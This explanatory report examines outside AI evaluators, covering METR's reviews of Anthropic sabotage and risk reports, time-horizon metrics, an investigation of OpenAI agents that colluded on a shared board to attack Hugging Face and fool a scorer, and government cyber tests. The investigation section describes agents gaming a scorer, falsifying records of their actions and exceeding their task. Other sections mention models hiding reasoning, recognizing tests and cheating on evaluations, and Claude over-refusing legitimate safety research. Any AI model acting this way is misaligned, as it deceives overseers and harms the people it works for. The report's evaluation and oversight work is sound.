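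### METR's reviews of the sabotage reports

METR has been more favorable toward Anthropic's reports on sabotage. In October 2025 it agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low. Anthropic argued mainly that the models were unreliable at long, complex tasks, could not reliably hide their reasoning during such tasks, and were unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

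METR mostly accepted this, but thought a model might pursue a bad goal almost by instinct, without writing anything incriminating in its chain of thought. If a developer penalizes a model during training whenever its written reasoning looks suspicious, the model may learn to leave out the suspicious part, leaving nothing for the developer's monitors to detect.

METR therefore asked how much training pressure Anthropic had put on the models' reasoning. Anthropic first said it was negligible. When METR asked for details, the company investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. This is the clearest case of an evaluator's question leading a developer to correct a factual claim about its models.

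The review also depended heavily on Anthropic's answers. METR had planned to interview employees who had not seen the company's responses, to check for misrepresentation, but had interviewed only one by publication. It could not directly verify the company's estimates of effective compute either.

METR (2026) was somewhat more critical in March, when it reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. It agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but its two major objections were that Anthropic had relied on artificial tests without analysing in depth whether the model recognized them as tests, and had offered little evidence of an upper limit on what the model could do by itself. METR said it was "uncertain" about one of the report's four main claims, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's assessment.

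One exchange in that review concerns a test of whether the model could secretly complete a harmful side task. Anthropic told METR privately that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model was probably less capable than the published score suggested. METR became slightly less worried about the model but slightly more inclined to expect undetected mistakes in Anthropic's other experiments, which seems like the right lesson.

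METR reviewed both Anthropic's original report and a revised draft, and recommended that readers use its review of the original. This let readers see what Anthropic had first thought good enough. A developer that can quietly fix its report before a review appears benefits from the criticism without being embarrassed by it.

METR also acknowledged that it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been public for weeks without a major incident. The lack of a major incident was reasonable evidence by March, but nobody could have used it to decide whether to release the model.

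### A survey of 16 employees

In its harshest published review of a risk argument, METR wrote in May 2026 that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion that Opus 4.6 could not automate research well enough to create a catastrophic risk. That conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff members, because most of the company's tests of autonomy had become too easy for the model.

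The most important question was whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest possible answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. The survey would have given the same reassuring result whether every respondent put the chance at 40% or at 1%.

Five of the 16 employees initially gave answers that implied a higher risk. After contacting them, Anthropic reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, so Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found no sign that the company had pressed these employees hard, though METR saw only summaries of the conversations. METR objected that Anthropic had followed up only with people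 whose answers implied a higher risk.

The survey's wording may have encouraged low answers too. Its stated purpose was to help rule a danger threshold in or out, and the key question appeared in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. METR's own randomized trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity had also made it sceptical that people can judge such effects well.

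METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because its own tests and months of public use had given no sign that Opus 4.6 could automate a dangerous field of research. METR would probably have disagreed if it had only had Anthropic's report to go on.

Anthropic did not use its veto over the review. METR expected the company to make two corrections, one about the missing answer and one about the word "modest", which the risk report had left out. Editing a sentence could not fix the other problems, which were the survey's size, its answer options and its central place in the argument.

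A broader criticism may have had more effect. METR argued that AI could speed up research dangerously even while people still chose its direction, so ruling out full automation was not enough. In July, Anthropic adopted a revised threshold that depends on how fast its models are improving. The timing is consistent with METR's influence, but Anthropic may have had other reasons for the change.

### Twice as fast

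In the November 2026 assessment, METR tried to measure this kind of acceleration directly. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and included about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR studied scores for unreleased models but did not use the models and, Brinsa notes, did not ask to.

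Its main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmark results into one score. METR compared how fast Anthropic's scores rose before and since October 2025. Several other figures accompanied this comparison, and they do not all measure the same thing.

| Speed-up | What the figure describes |
|---|---|
| 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) | Growth in Anthropic's benchmark index since October 2025, compared with its earlier rate |
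| 1.1 to 2.9 times | The same comparison under other assumptions |
| 1.4 times | The same comparison when METR included other developers' models |
| About 2 times | METR's overall judgment for well-specified tasks, based partly on redacted evidence |
| 1.97 times | One indicator in Anthropic's private August report, as METR calculated it |
| About 12 times | Anthropic staff's informal estimate of how much faster they work with the best internal model |

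The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include, so the true uncertainty is larger. METR suggested that the lower figure of 1.4 might arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or because other developers tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could argue that Anthropic had made one large jump with Mythos and then returned to its old pace. The data on unreleased models makes a lasting acceleration more plausible.

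METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it by October 2026, although other factors had probably mattered a lot in late 2025. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that would take a day or two to program, and now tried many more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from increasing over the next year.

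### The wording and the threshold

In August, Anthropic told the public that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research, as Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported. METR derived a speedup of 1.97 times from the private report. The gap between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty in all these estimates, so Anthropic could not have known whether the speedup had reached 2. Its public statement did not indicate this.

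That wording has a reasonable defence. Suppose the rate of progress had doubled and AI explained 80% of the increase. Without AI's extra help, progress would have been about 1.2 times the old rate, so AI made it about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. On that measure, "not yet by a factor of 2" is correct.

But Anthropic's policy apparently uses the overall rate of progress. According to the summary of the July version in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, provided that AI is a plausible cause. METR thought the models of mid-July might already have crossed this early warning threshold. That is compatible with METR's view that the models' catastrophic risk was low, since an early warning is supposed to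 come before the danger.

In a securities filing from the start of November, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR published its findings on 5 November, and in an amended filing on 10 November Anthropic said that it had met the threshold. The company based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. It therefore accepted that the threshold applied without accepting METR's suggestion that it might have applied since July. METR may have hastened the announcement, but the earlier filing shows that Anthropic was already close to making it.

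Cotra was blunter than her employer, concluding that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already. She was writing only for herself and had not seen the redacted evidence. She also argued that a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger increase in what researchers get done. If growth in computing power supplied between a third and half of the earlier pace and has not sped up, software must improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before for the overall pace to double.

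Software research needs both labour and computing power for experiments. In Cotra's simple model the two matter equally, so labour must grow by the square of the software speed-up. She allowed for a speed-up of 2 to 3 times, which requires 4 to 9 times as much labour. She raised her rough estimate to 10 times because new ideas also get harder to find. This is close to the staff's figure of 12, but the agreement is weak evidence because their figure came from emoji votes in an office chat.

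Mowshowitz was surprised that so many people, including METR, found the result surprising. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 about six weeks earlier. METR added a test of the company's account against internal data.

### Criticism without a call to halt

Apollo's advice on the early Opus 4 is the only clear recommendation against deployment among these cases. When Apollo declined to assess Opus 4.6, it was commenting on its own tests, and it left the decision to Anthropic. METR criticized Anthropic's evidence and reasoning in its reviews, but in every one it accepted that the catastrophic risk was low. Its two reviews from spring 2026 had a category for "critical" issues, meaning flaws serious enough to make METR significantly disagree with the report's main conclusion, but METR did not put any issue in that category.

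METR may have been right each time that the risk was low. The absence of a catastrophe does not prove this, because a model with a 2% chance of causing one would usually cause none. A lenient evaluator and an accurate one would both have agreed with Anthropic about models that turned out to be harmless. METR's rejection of the February report's reasoning is better evidence of its independence, since it could have endorsed the conclusion without commenting on the survey.

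The May review also comes closest to showing what a call to halt might have looked like. METR agreed with Anthropic partly because Opus 4.6 had been in public use for months. If METR had received the same argument before release, without that experience or its own test results, it would probably have rejected the conclusion. Anthropic would then have had to decide whether to release the model anyway. No developer has yet faced that decision in any published case.

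Useful changes followed several criticisms. Anthropic corrected its account of training pressure after questions from METR. After the UK institute complained that Claude models refused to help with legitimate safety research, Anthropic reproduced the problem and cut the refusal rate in its own test from about 60% to 14% with Opus 4.6. These changes were relatively easy to make, and the second made the model more useful. No outside evaluator is known to have stopped a release by itself.

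Evaluators may have given stronger warnings that outsiders have never seen. Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) covered the advice on Opus 4 by quoting Apollo's notes from Anthropic's own safety report. During its sabotage review, METR needed permission even to discuss the early snapshot with Apollo. If another developer received similar advice and left it out of its system card, other evaluators might not hear of it either.

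## Research that no developer commissions

Anyone can pay to use a public model, so an evaluator can study one without a contract with the developer and publish the results without its permission. METR's best-known research, a chart of the length of tasks AI models can complete, mostly uses public models, as did its 2025 trial of whether AI tools make programmers faster. METR chose both questions itself, whereas a developer that invites an outside evaluation usually has a say in what it covers.

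### How METR measures a time horizon

Models soon get nearly everything right on an ordinary benchmark, and a score of 70% means little to most people. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, proposed measuring models in units of human working time instead. They put together 170 tasks, mostly in software. These include identifying which of four files is a shell script, which takes a person about three seconds, and writing a much faster version of a program that tests trading strategies, which takes about eight hours.

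Skilled people with about five years' experience on average made timed attempts at most of the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which one very slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary average. Researchers had to estimate the length of 21 tasks. Each model then attempted each task about eight times.

Models generally succeed less often on longer tasks. Kwa and colleagues described this with a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and falls from nearly 100% to nearly 0%:

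p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × log₂(h / t)))

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the length of the task, and s is how steeply success falls each time the length doubles. When t equals h, p is 50%, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. The researchers find the values of h and s that best fit each model's results.

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 12 hours and a slope of 0.6 per doubling. For an 80% chance of success, s × log₂(h / t) must equal the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.31, the number of times 12 hours must be halved. This is the same as dividing by about five, so the 80% horizon is roughly 2.4 hours.

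| Length of task for a person | Model's predicted chance of success |
|---|---|
| 45 minutes | 92% |
| 2.4 hours | 80% |
| 6 hours | 65% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 24 hours | 35% |
| 48 hours | 23% |

The invented slope is realistic, since Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people 12 hours, though it is often misread as the time a model can work alone. Models are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of the same length, rather than being 50% on each. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. It always succeeded at a third of tasks of roughly that length, always failed at a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

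The human times also come from people who are new to the task. When METR gave contractors some of its own programming jobs, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. A model with a 12-hour horizon might therefore match only what an experienced employee does in an hour or two.

### From seven months to four

In 2025, Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, from two seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. They were more confident in the trend than in any single model's horizon, because unusually easy tasks would raise every model's result.

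By early 2026 the strongest models were close to the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, as Cotra (2026) notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. METR later warned that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable with those tasks.

METR then added much longer tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, tested public models on these and on more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially and puts the doubling time on METR's earlier chart at four months. At that pace, the time horizon grows eightfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold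 at a doubling time of seven months.

Models were weaker at tasks that depend on judgment. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more creative tests and wasn't surprised by the results.

### What critics say about the chart

Better results can lower a model's estimated horizon. In March, METR (2026) reported that when it changed Opus 4.6's results so that the model succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. The model's actual failures on a few very easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallower, which lengthened the horizon. METR had also just corrected a modelling mistake, and the correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

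Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, object in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) to treating every doubling of the time horizon as equal progress. They used METR's data to estimate how hard each task was for AI models. Difficulty barely rose between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, then climbed fairly steadily, so a jump from three minutes to 30 is much easier than one from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold. They did not dispute that time horizons have grown exponentially.

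The human completion times are another weak point. For 29% of the tasks in its later set of 228, METR used an expert's estimate instead of timed attempts. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) accounted for this and for people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out. Counting the failures raised time horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The analysis did not test for the bias that would arise if METR had stronger people attempt the harder tasks, as it may have done.

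A more basic objection is that tidy tasks with automatic scoring don't resemble most work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the trend with data that OpenAI and Google have published on how their own staff use AI. At 80% success, the trend implied horizons 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Some of that gap comes from Naam's method, which converts scores on another index into METR's units instead of using METR's own measurements. But a gap that large is hard to explain by conversion alone, and METR's finding about contractors and maintainers also supports the objection.

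The growth rate on METR's kind of task is fairly reliable, but an individual model's time horizon is uncertain, and neither is much help in predicting when AI could do a particular job. People have used METR's chart to support claims about all three. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who called the chart "many people's first introduction to the case that AI will be a big deal."

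Most of these critics could do their work because METR publishes its data and analysis code, though it keeps most of the tasks private so that developers can't train on them. Nobody could check METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic in the same way.

### Programmers who thought they were faster

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) reports a randomized trial of AI coding tools that METR ran in early 2025. METR recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. They completed 246 tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or forbid the use of AI. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

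The programmers' tasks took 19% longer with AI. They had expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards they believed the reduction had been 20%.

The 19% figure is almost no guide to AI tools today, because the sixteen participants knew their code very well, unlike typical programmers, and the models are long out of date. The gap between what people believed and what happened is more likely to still matter. A year later, it gave METR a reason to doubt Anthropic's survey of 16 employees. METR could not have got that evidence from Anthropic's documents.

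METR has since tried other ways to measure the effect. In February, METR (2026) described automated analysis of coding agents' transcripts, and that spring it published a survey and economic modelling. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot in which everyone had the same task of making a model-training script run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what people using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

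The pilot compares two AI models and has no group working without AI, so it does not overturn the 2025 result. Its task also has a clear measure of success, and models do best on such tasks. METR published the pilot as a research note, which gets less internal review than its main papers.

### Six days with OpenAI's records

Public models were of little use for finding out why OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. On 28 July METR published a proposal for outside investigations of such incidents, and the next day it agreed terms with OpenAI. METR later thanked OpenAI for including it in the company's own inquiry. METR took no payment, so nobody commissioned the investigation in the sense of paying for it, but it required OpenAI's consent.

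The agreement covered seven questions. Six resembled questions from METR's proposal. The seventh, which OpenAI requested, was whether the test the agents were taking, ExploitGym, had contributed to their behaviour. The answer could shift some blame from OpenAI's models to the test, but the question was reasonable. ExploitGym's designers estimated that 30% to 40% of its tasks were impossible to solve in the intended way, and agents with impossible tasks looked widely for ways to cheat.

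Investigators from METR and Redwood Research first received about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the attack. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back and supplied a broader set. They eventually had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw chains of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. They traced a random sample of messages back to the senders and concluded that the transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the activity. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers.

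About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had found a way to communicate on a shared message board. Roughly 700 of them joined the attack, including more than 90% of those that had already been on the board for some hours.

The agents seem to have mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored so that they could fool the scorer. METR had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. The model classified 97 as interested in the scorer, which was the main motive for around 60. About 30 mainly wanted solutions or other agents' records. METR did not have time to check these classifications carefully.

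Many agents also wanted to help what they called the "collective", and some gave up their own chance of passing to gather information for the others. They often recognized that the attack was outside their task and sometimes wondered whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. At least 7% of the transcripts contained small falsified records of the agents' actions. The agents were trying to deceive a check on how they had obtained their answers, but OpenAI had never set up such a check.

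### What the investigation left out

In its July proposal, METR also asked how such behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse. According to The Decoder, METR acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months. The agreement with OpenAI covered none of these questions. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the quality of its internal inquiry, and events after 13 July, when agents went on to compromise some of OpenAI's own systems.

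The report is therefore good evidence of what the agents did to Hugging Face and fairly good evidence of the reasons they gave. It gives little help in judging how far OpenAI was at fault, a subject that would have been much more uncomfortable for the company.

The investigators also had too much material to read themselves, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the analysis, using about $400,000 of free credit from OpenAI. About 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of Sol, and the rest were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI had since shut off. In one case, Sol described an agent's plainly malicious and deceptive act without making clear that it was malicious or deceptive. METR did not catch Sol lying but was not confident that it would have noticed. Using another company's model would probably have meant sending OpenAI's confidential records to a competitor.

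OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. It limited METR to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. The private version had more than 100, so METR paraphrased others. METR wrote that it had mentioned every important redaction. METR edited the report's emphasis and tone after hearing from OpenAI, whereas a similar review of its GPT-5.6 Sol report had not changed the tone.

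METR felt pressure even without a fee. It knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and it wrote with unusual frankness that this had affected judgment calls in drafting, editing and redaction. It stood by its conclusions, but readers can't tell which sentences would otherwise have been harsher.

### Studies that need only public documents

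Evaluators can avoid most of their dependence on developers by working from what companies have already published. Apollo did this in 2025 with *AI Behind Closed Doors*, which analyzed what could go wrong when developers use their strongest models internally. It argued that AI could speed up a company's research without outsiders noticing, and that a scheming model might do damage before any public release. Apollo could make these arguments without a developer's help, but it could not find out how any particular developer was using its own models. METR needed access to four companies to start answering that question in its Frontier Risk Report.

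METR also compares the safety policies in which companies say how they will test for and respond to severe risks. Its list includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, G42, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, and it last updated the comparison in December 2025. Readers can use it to spot a company that has promised very little, but not to check whether a company keeps its promises.

METR is not neutral about these policies, though. In September 2023 it published an article explaining why it found an early form of them, "responsible scaling policies", promising. If it concluded that such policies had mostly failed, it would have to admit its own mistake.

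### What still depends on the developers

Even research on public models leaves evaluators with some ties to developers. METR runs much of this research on free tokens, and its time horizon chart includes an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which METR presumably got from Anthropic.

METR has also had to rely on a developer's word when interpreting its own results. When it left out the public tasks, about 15% of the total, Opus 4.6's time horizon fell by 40%, to just over seven hours. One possible explanation was that Anthropic had trained the model on those tasks. METR asked, and Anthropic said it had not. METR found this believable because the model is generally strong at that type of task, but METR could not inspect the training data.

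Researchers also take jobs at the companies. By the time Kwa and colleagues published the time horizon paper, one of its authors was working at Anthropic. A researcher who hopes to make the same move might avoid a study that would annoy a future employer, and there would be no sign of that choice in any contract or redaction.

The wish for future access could have the same effect. An evaluator that wants Google to take part in its next assessment has a reason to soften its criticism of Google now, even in a paper that Google cannot block. METR's admission about the Hugging Face report is some evidence for this concern, though that report depended on OpenAI's cooperation throughout.

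The time horizon chart is a weak test of whether METR gives in to such pressure, because hardly anyone in the field has a reason to dislike it. Rapid progress attracts investors to developers and persuades donors who worry about AI that METR's work is urgent. The programmer trial is better evidence, because METR published it even though the result was awkward for companies selling coding tools and did not make AI look powerful.

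METR publishes its estimate for a model once the model is public and METR is confident in the estimate, a rule that would help with the chart. But METR also skips some models for lack of staff time, and its page had no figures for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5. METR could make the rule easier to check by announcing which models it has started to measure, at least those already on sale.

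## Evaluators and government AI institutes

Governments have their own money and can pass laws, so they could in principle free evaluators from much of their dependence on developers. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023, says it had studied more than 30 frontier systems by the end of 2025. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The European AI Office is part of the European Commission. These bodies fund private evaluators, work alongside them and sometimes compete with them.

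### Grants, contracts and joint work

AISI is one of METR's donors, and Apollo has built tests under government contract. AISI also paid Epoch AI to ask AI researchers how soon AI might automate their work and how to test for that. In February 2026, AISI announced the first 60 projects in a program of alignment research with total funding of £27 million.

The European AI Office, part of the European Commission, buys technical help from METR, and that work could put METR's access to AI companies at risk. The Commission can now evaluate those companies. If the Commission used METR's methods to act against Anthropic, Anthropic could do little to the Commission but could end its arrangement with METR.

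Other relationships involve no payment. METR belongs to a California task force on cybersecurity and to a consortium that the US government set up around its original AI Safety Institute. AISI worked with Irregular on research into token budgets for cyberattack tests. AISI also gives away software, including Inspect, which it released in 2024 for running evaluations, and Transect, a newer tool that helps evaluators follow what an agent did. Evaluators who use the same software can repeat one another's tests more easily, and they would keep their copies if a future government closed AISI.

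Governments also test models together. The British and American institutes agreed in April 2024 to share research, access to models and expert staff. That year they jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. In July 2026 they found that the Chinese model Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed American models in cyber ability.

### Competition for staff and access

AISI recruits from the same small pool of people as METR and Apollo. Within a few months of its founding, it had hired leaders from DeepMind and Oxford. By May 2024 it had more than 30 technical researchers, which is more than METR lists today.

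Neither independent evaluators nor government institutes are consistently better funded. CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. In six months, METR secured funding commitments worth seven times CAISSI's yearly budget, though it may spend the money over several years.

Institutes and nonprofits also want to test models in the same weeks before a release, and they need answers from the same developers' staff. Some of their work overlaps. For example, AISI and METR have both tried to get past the systems that companies use to monitor their own models. A developer short of time could reasonably ask why it should give both kinds of evaluator access.

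Companies do not always favor government institutes over nonprofits when granting access. Anthropic did not give AISI access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, but it has let METR work inside the company. A company may feel safer with a nonprofit that has signed a detailed contract than with an agency that could pass what it learns to regulators or ministers, although Anthropic may have had other reasons.

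### What governments know and nonprofits can say

The best reason to have a government tester is its access to secret information. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024) explains that state-backed evaluators can use national security information in their tests, and that describing in detail how an attack might happen often requires highly sensitive facts about the attackers. METR and SecureBio could design better tests if they knew which steps real attackers had failed at, but intelligence agencies are unlikely to tell them.

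Governments can also act on what they find. AISI shares its work with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cybersecurity agency, which publishes advice to businesses. Governments can bring companies and other governments together too, as they did in Seoul in July 2026, when the international network of institutes discussed how to run evaluations.

If classified evidence led AISI to call a model dangerous, the public would have to trust AISI's judgment, much as readers had to trust METR's after Anthropic's redactions. A nonprofit has no official secrets to protect. It can work with several governments at once, as METR does, and doesn't need government approval for its reports, though it usually has to negotiate with the developer instead.

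### From voluntary access to legal powers

Government institutes, like other evaluators, have mostly depended on invitations from developers. AISI describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as "voluntary collaborations". It also has research partnerships with Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and has published joint research with Anthropic. AISI earns no fees from these companies, but joint research gives it the same conflict of interest as Apollo.

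This changed in Europe on 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power under the EU's AI Act to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers, The Next Web reported. A developer that wants to sell in Europe can't treat such an evaluation as voluntary. The Commission still lacks much of the necessary expertise, so it buys help from METR and from the consortium that includes SecureBio. METR has no regulatory authority of its own, but its staff know how to look for a model's attempts to escape control.

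The American position is less clear. A June executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until July. An analysis in the legal publication Lawfare called the result a licensing system in practice. A company that has seen this happen may not feel free to refuse a test. But export controls let the government block a model without giving government testers any right to examine it, so CAISSI could still lack information about that model.

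### The Zero Energy test

A test that AISI published on 1 December 2026 illustrates what a public body can disclose. It covered OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra, with the older GPT-5.6 Sol for comparison. Each model had to break into Zero Energy, a simulated company network, without human help.

Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the Zero Energy network. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the NCSC reviewed the design. AISI had planted a way in on its earlier networks, but not on Zero Energy.

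| Model | Runs in which it succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

According to AISI, Claude Mythos Preview, the best model it had tested as of April, took over a smaller, weakly defended network in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, had expected Zero Energy to hold out for much longer.

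With 12 successes in 12 runs, the true success rate on this network is unlikely to be below about 78%. Headlines cited the fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median run took nearly three times as long and cost more than three times as much, which is still very cheap for a break-in.

AISI was open about the test's limits. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) states that the models' cyber safeguards were off, so the results do not describe the versions the public can use. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the network also had no security team watching it, and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The error makes it harder to know how the models would have done from the intended starting point. AISI reported the error along with the number of runs, their cost and the dates of the test,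 which is more than a system card usually includes about an outside evaluation.

AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, and OpenAI released it on 17 November. In 2024, AISI had written that a significant jump in ability should lead to in-depth testing over several weeks. AISI may have studied this model in other ways, but four days was a short time to test it on AISI's hardest network. AISI published the results two weeks after the release. Until then, the public had to rely on OpenAI's own rating of the model's cyber ability as "Critical", the company's term for a very dangerous level.

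AISI agreed with that rating, so the case doesn't show what AISI would have done, or what OpenAI would have allowed it to publish, if AISI had thought the rating was too low. AISI also tested only OpenAI's models, though it expects to test other companies' models later. For now, readers can't tell whether the Astra models are unusually dangerous or their main rivals could do the same.

SecureBio tested the same model for biological risks. It received access on 26 October, gave OpenAI its first findings four days later and delivered its final report on 13 November, according to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). With OpenAI's separate filters off, an early version of the model rarely refused requests for help evading biosecurity screening. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every such request in the test. Versions with the full safeguards had refused them throughout.

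SecureBio published on 2 December, one day after AISI, even though nonprofits don't have to wait for a minister before publishing. Its advantage was the time it had with the model, because it could report a problem early enough for OpenAI to fix it before release.

### Institutes as a check on private evaluators

A government institute could check private evaluators by repeating work that the evaluators can't publish. The DNA-screening technique that SecureBio withheld is a good candidate, since a government scientist could read it and say whether SecureBio had judged it correctly.

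AISI's results on hacking can't be used to check SecureBio's results on biology, even though both organizations tested the same model. SecureBio and the US center both tested GPT-5.5 on biology, but outsiders can compare their tests only if both evaluators publish enough about them.

In July 2026, AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, soon after METR had found the same problem with GPT-5.6 Sol. The two organizations used different tasks, so METR's result was probably not just a fault in its own tests.

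AISI would have its own conflicts of interest if it formally inspected evaluators. It funds METR, has done research with Irregular, and had a testing accident like Irregular's. AISI responded well to the accident, publishing an account of it and later a study of why Mythos 5 had attempted an unauthorized attack. But it would be odd for AISI to judge whether Irregular's precautions were adequate without someone else judging AISI's.

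### Political pressure on the US center

CAISI shows how quickly a government evaluator can lose its independence. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired them within days. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned after three months (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, July 2026). The head of CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, has been acting director since.

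The center also stopped publishing its research, and in August Congress began asking why. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the plan to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

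Critics fear the White House could alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the center more attention and money. Both could happen. There is no public evidence that anyone has changed a result, but outsiders would struggle to find any while the center publishes nothing.

OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the center more money and support, which suggests that developers don't always want weak examiners. But if the request succeeded, the center would get part of its budget because a company it tests lobbied for it.

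The testing framework is secret too. In September, Hale (2026) reported in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* that the nonprofit Protect Democracy had sued federal agencies over it. The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the government later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The refusal came from Cairncross's office. A public body is in theory more open to scrutiny than METR, since nobody could bring a similar suit to see METR's files, but the public learned more that month from METR's redacted report on Anthropic than from the government about its own tests.

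The British institute replaced "Safety" in its name with "Security" in February 2025. It has since published studies of persuasion, flattery by chatbots and whether AI systems admit to being AI, so its work extends beyond the hackers and terrorists that the new name might suggest. The name change seems to have affected its work less than the turnover of directors and the White House's involvement have affected CAISI's.

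### White House suspicion of evaluators

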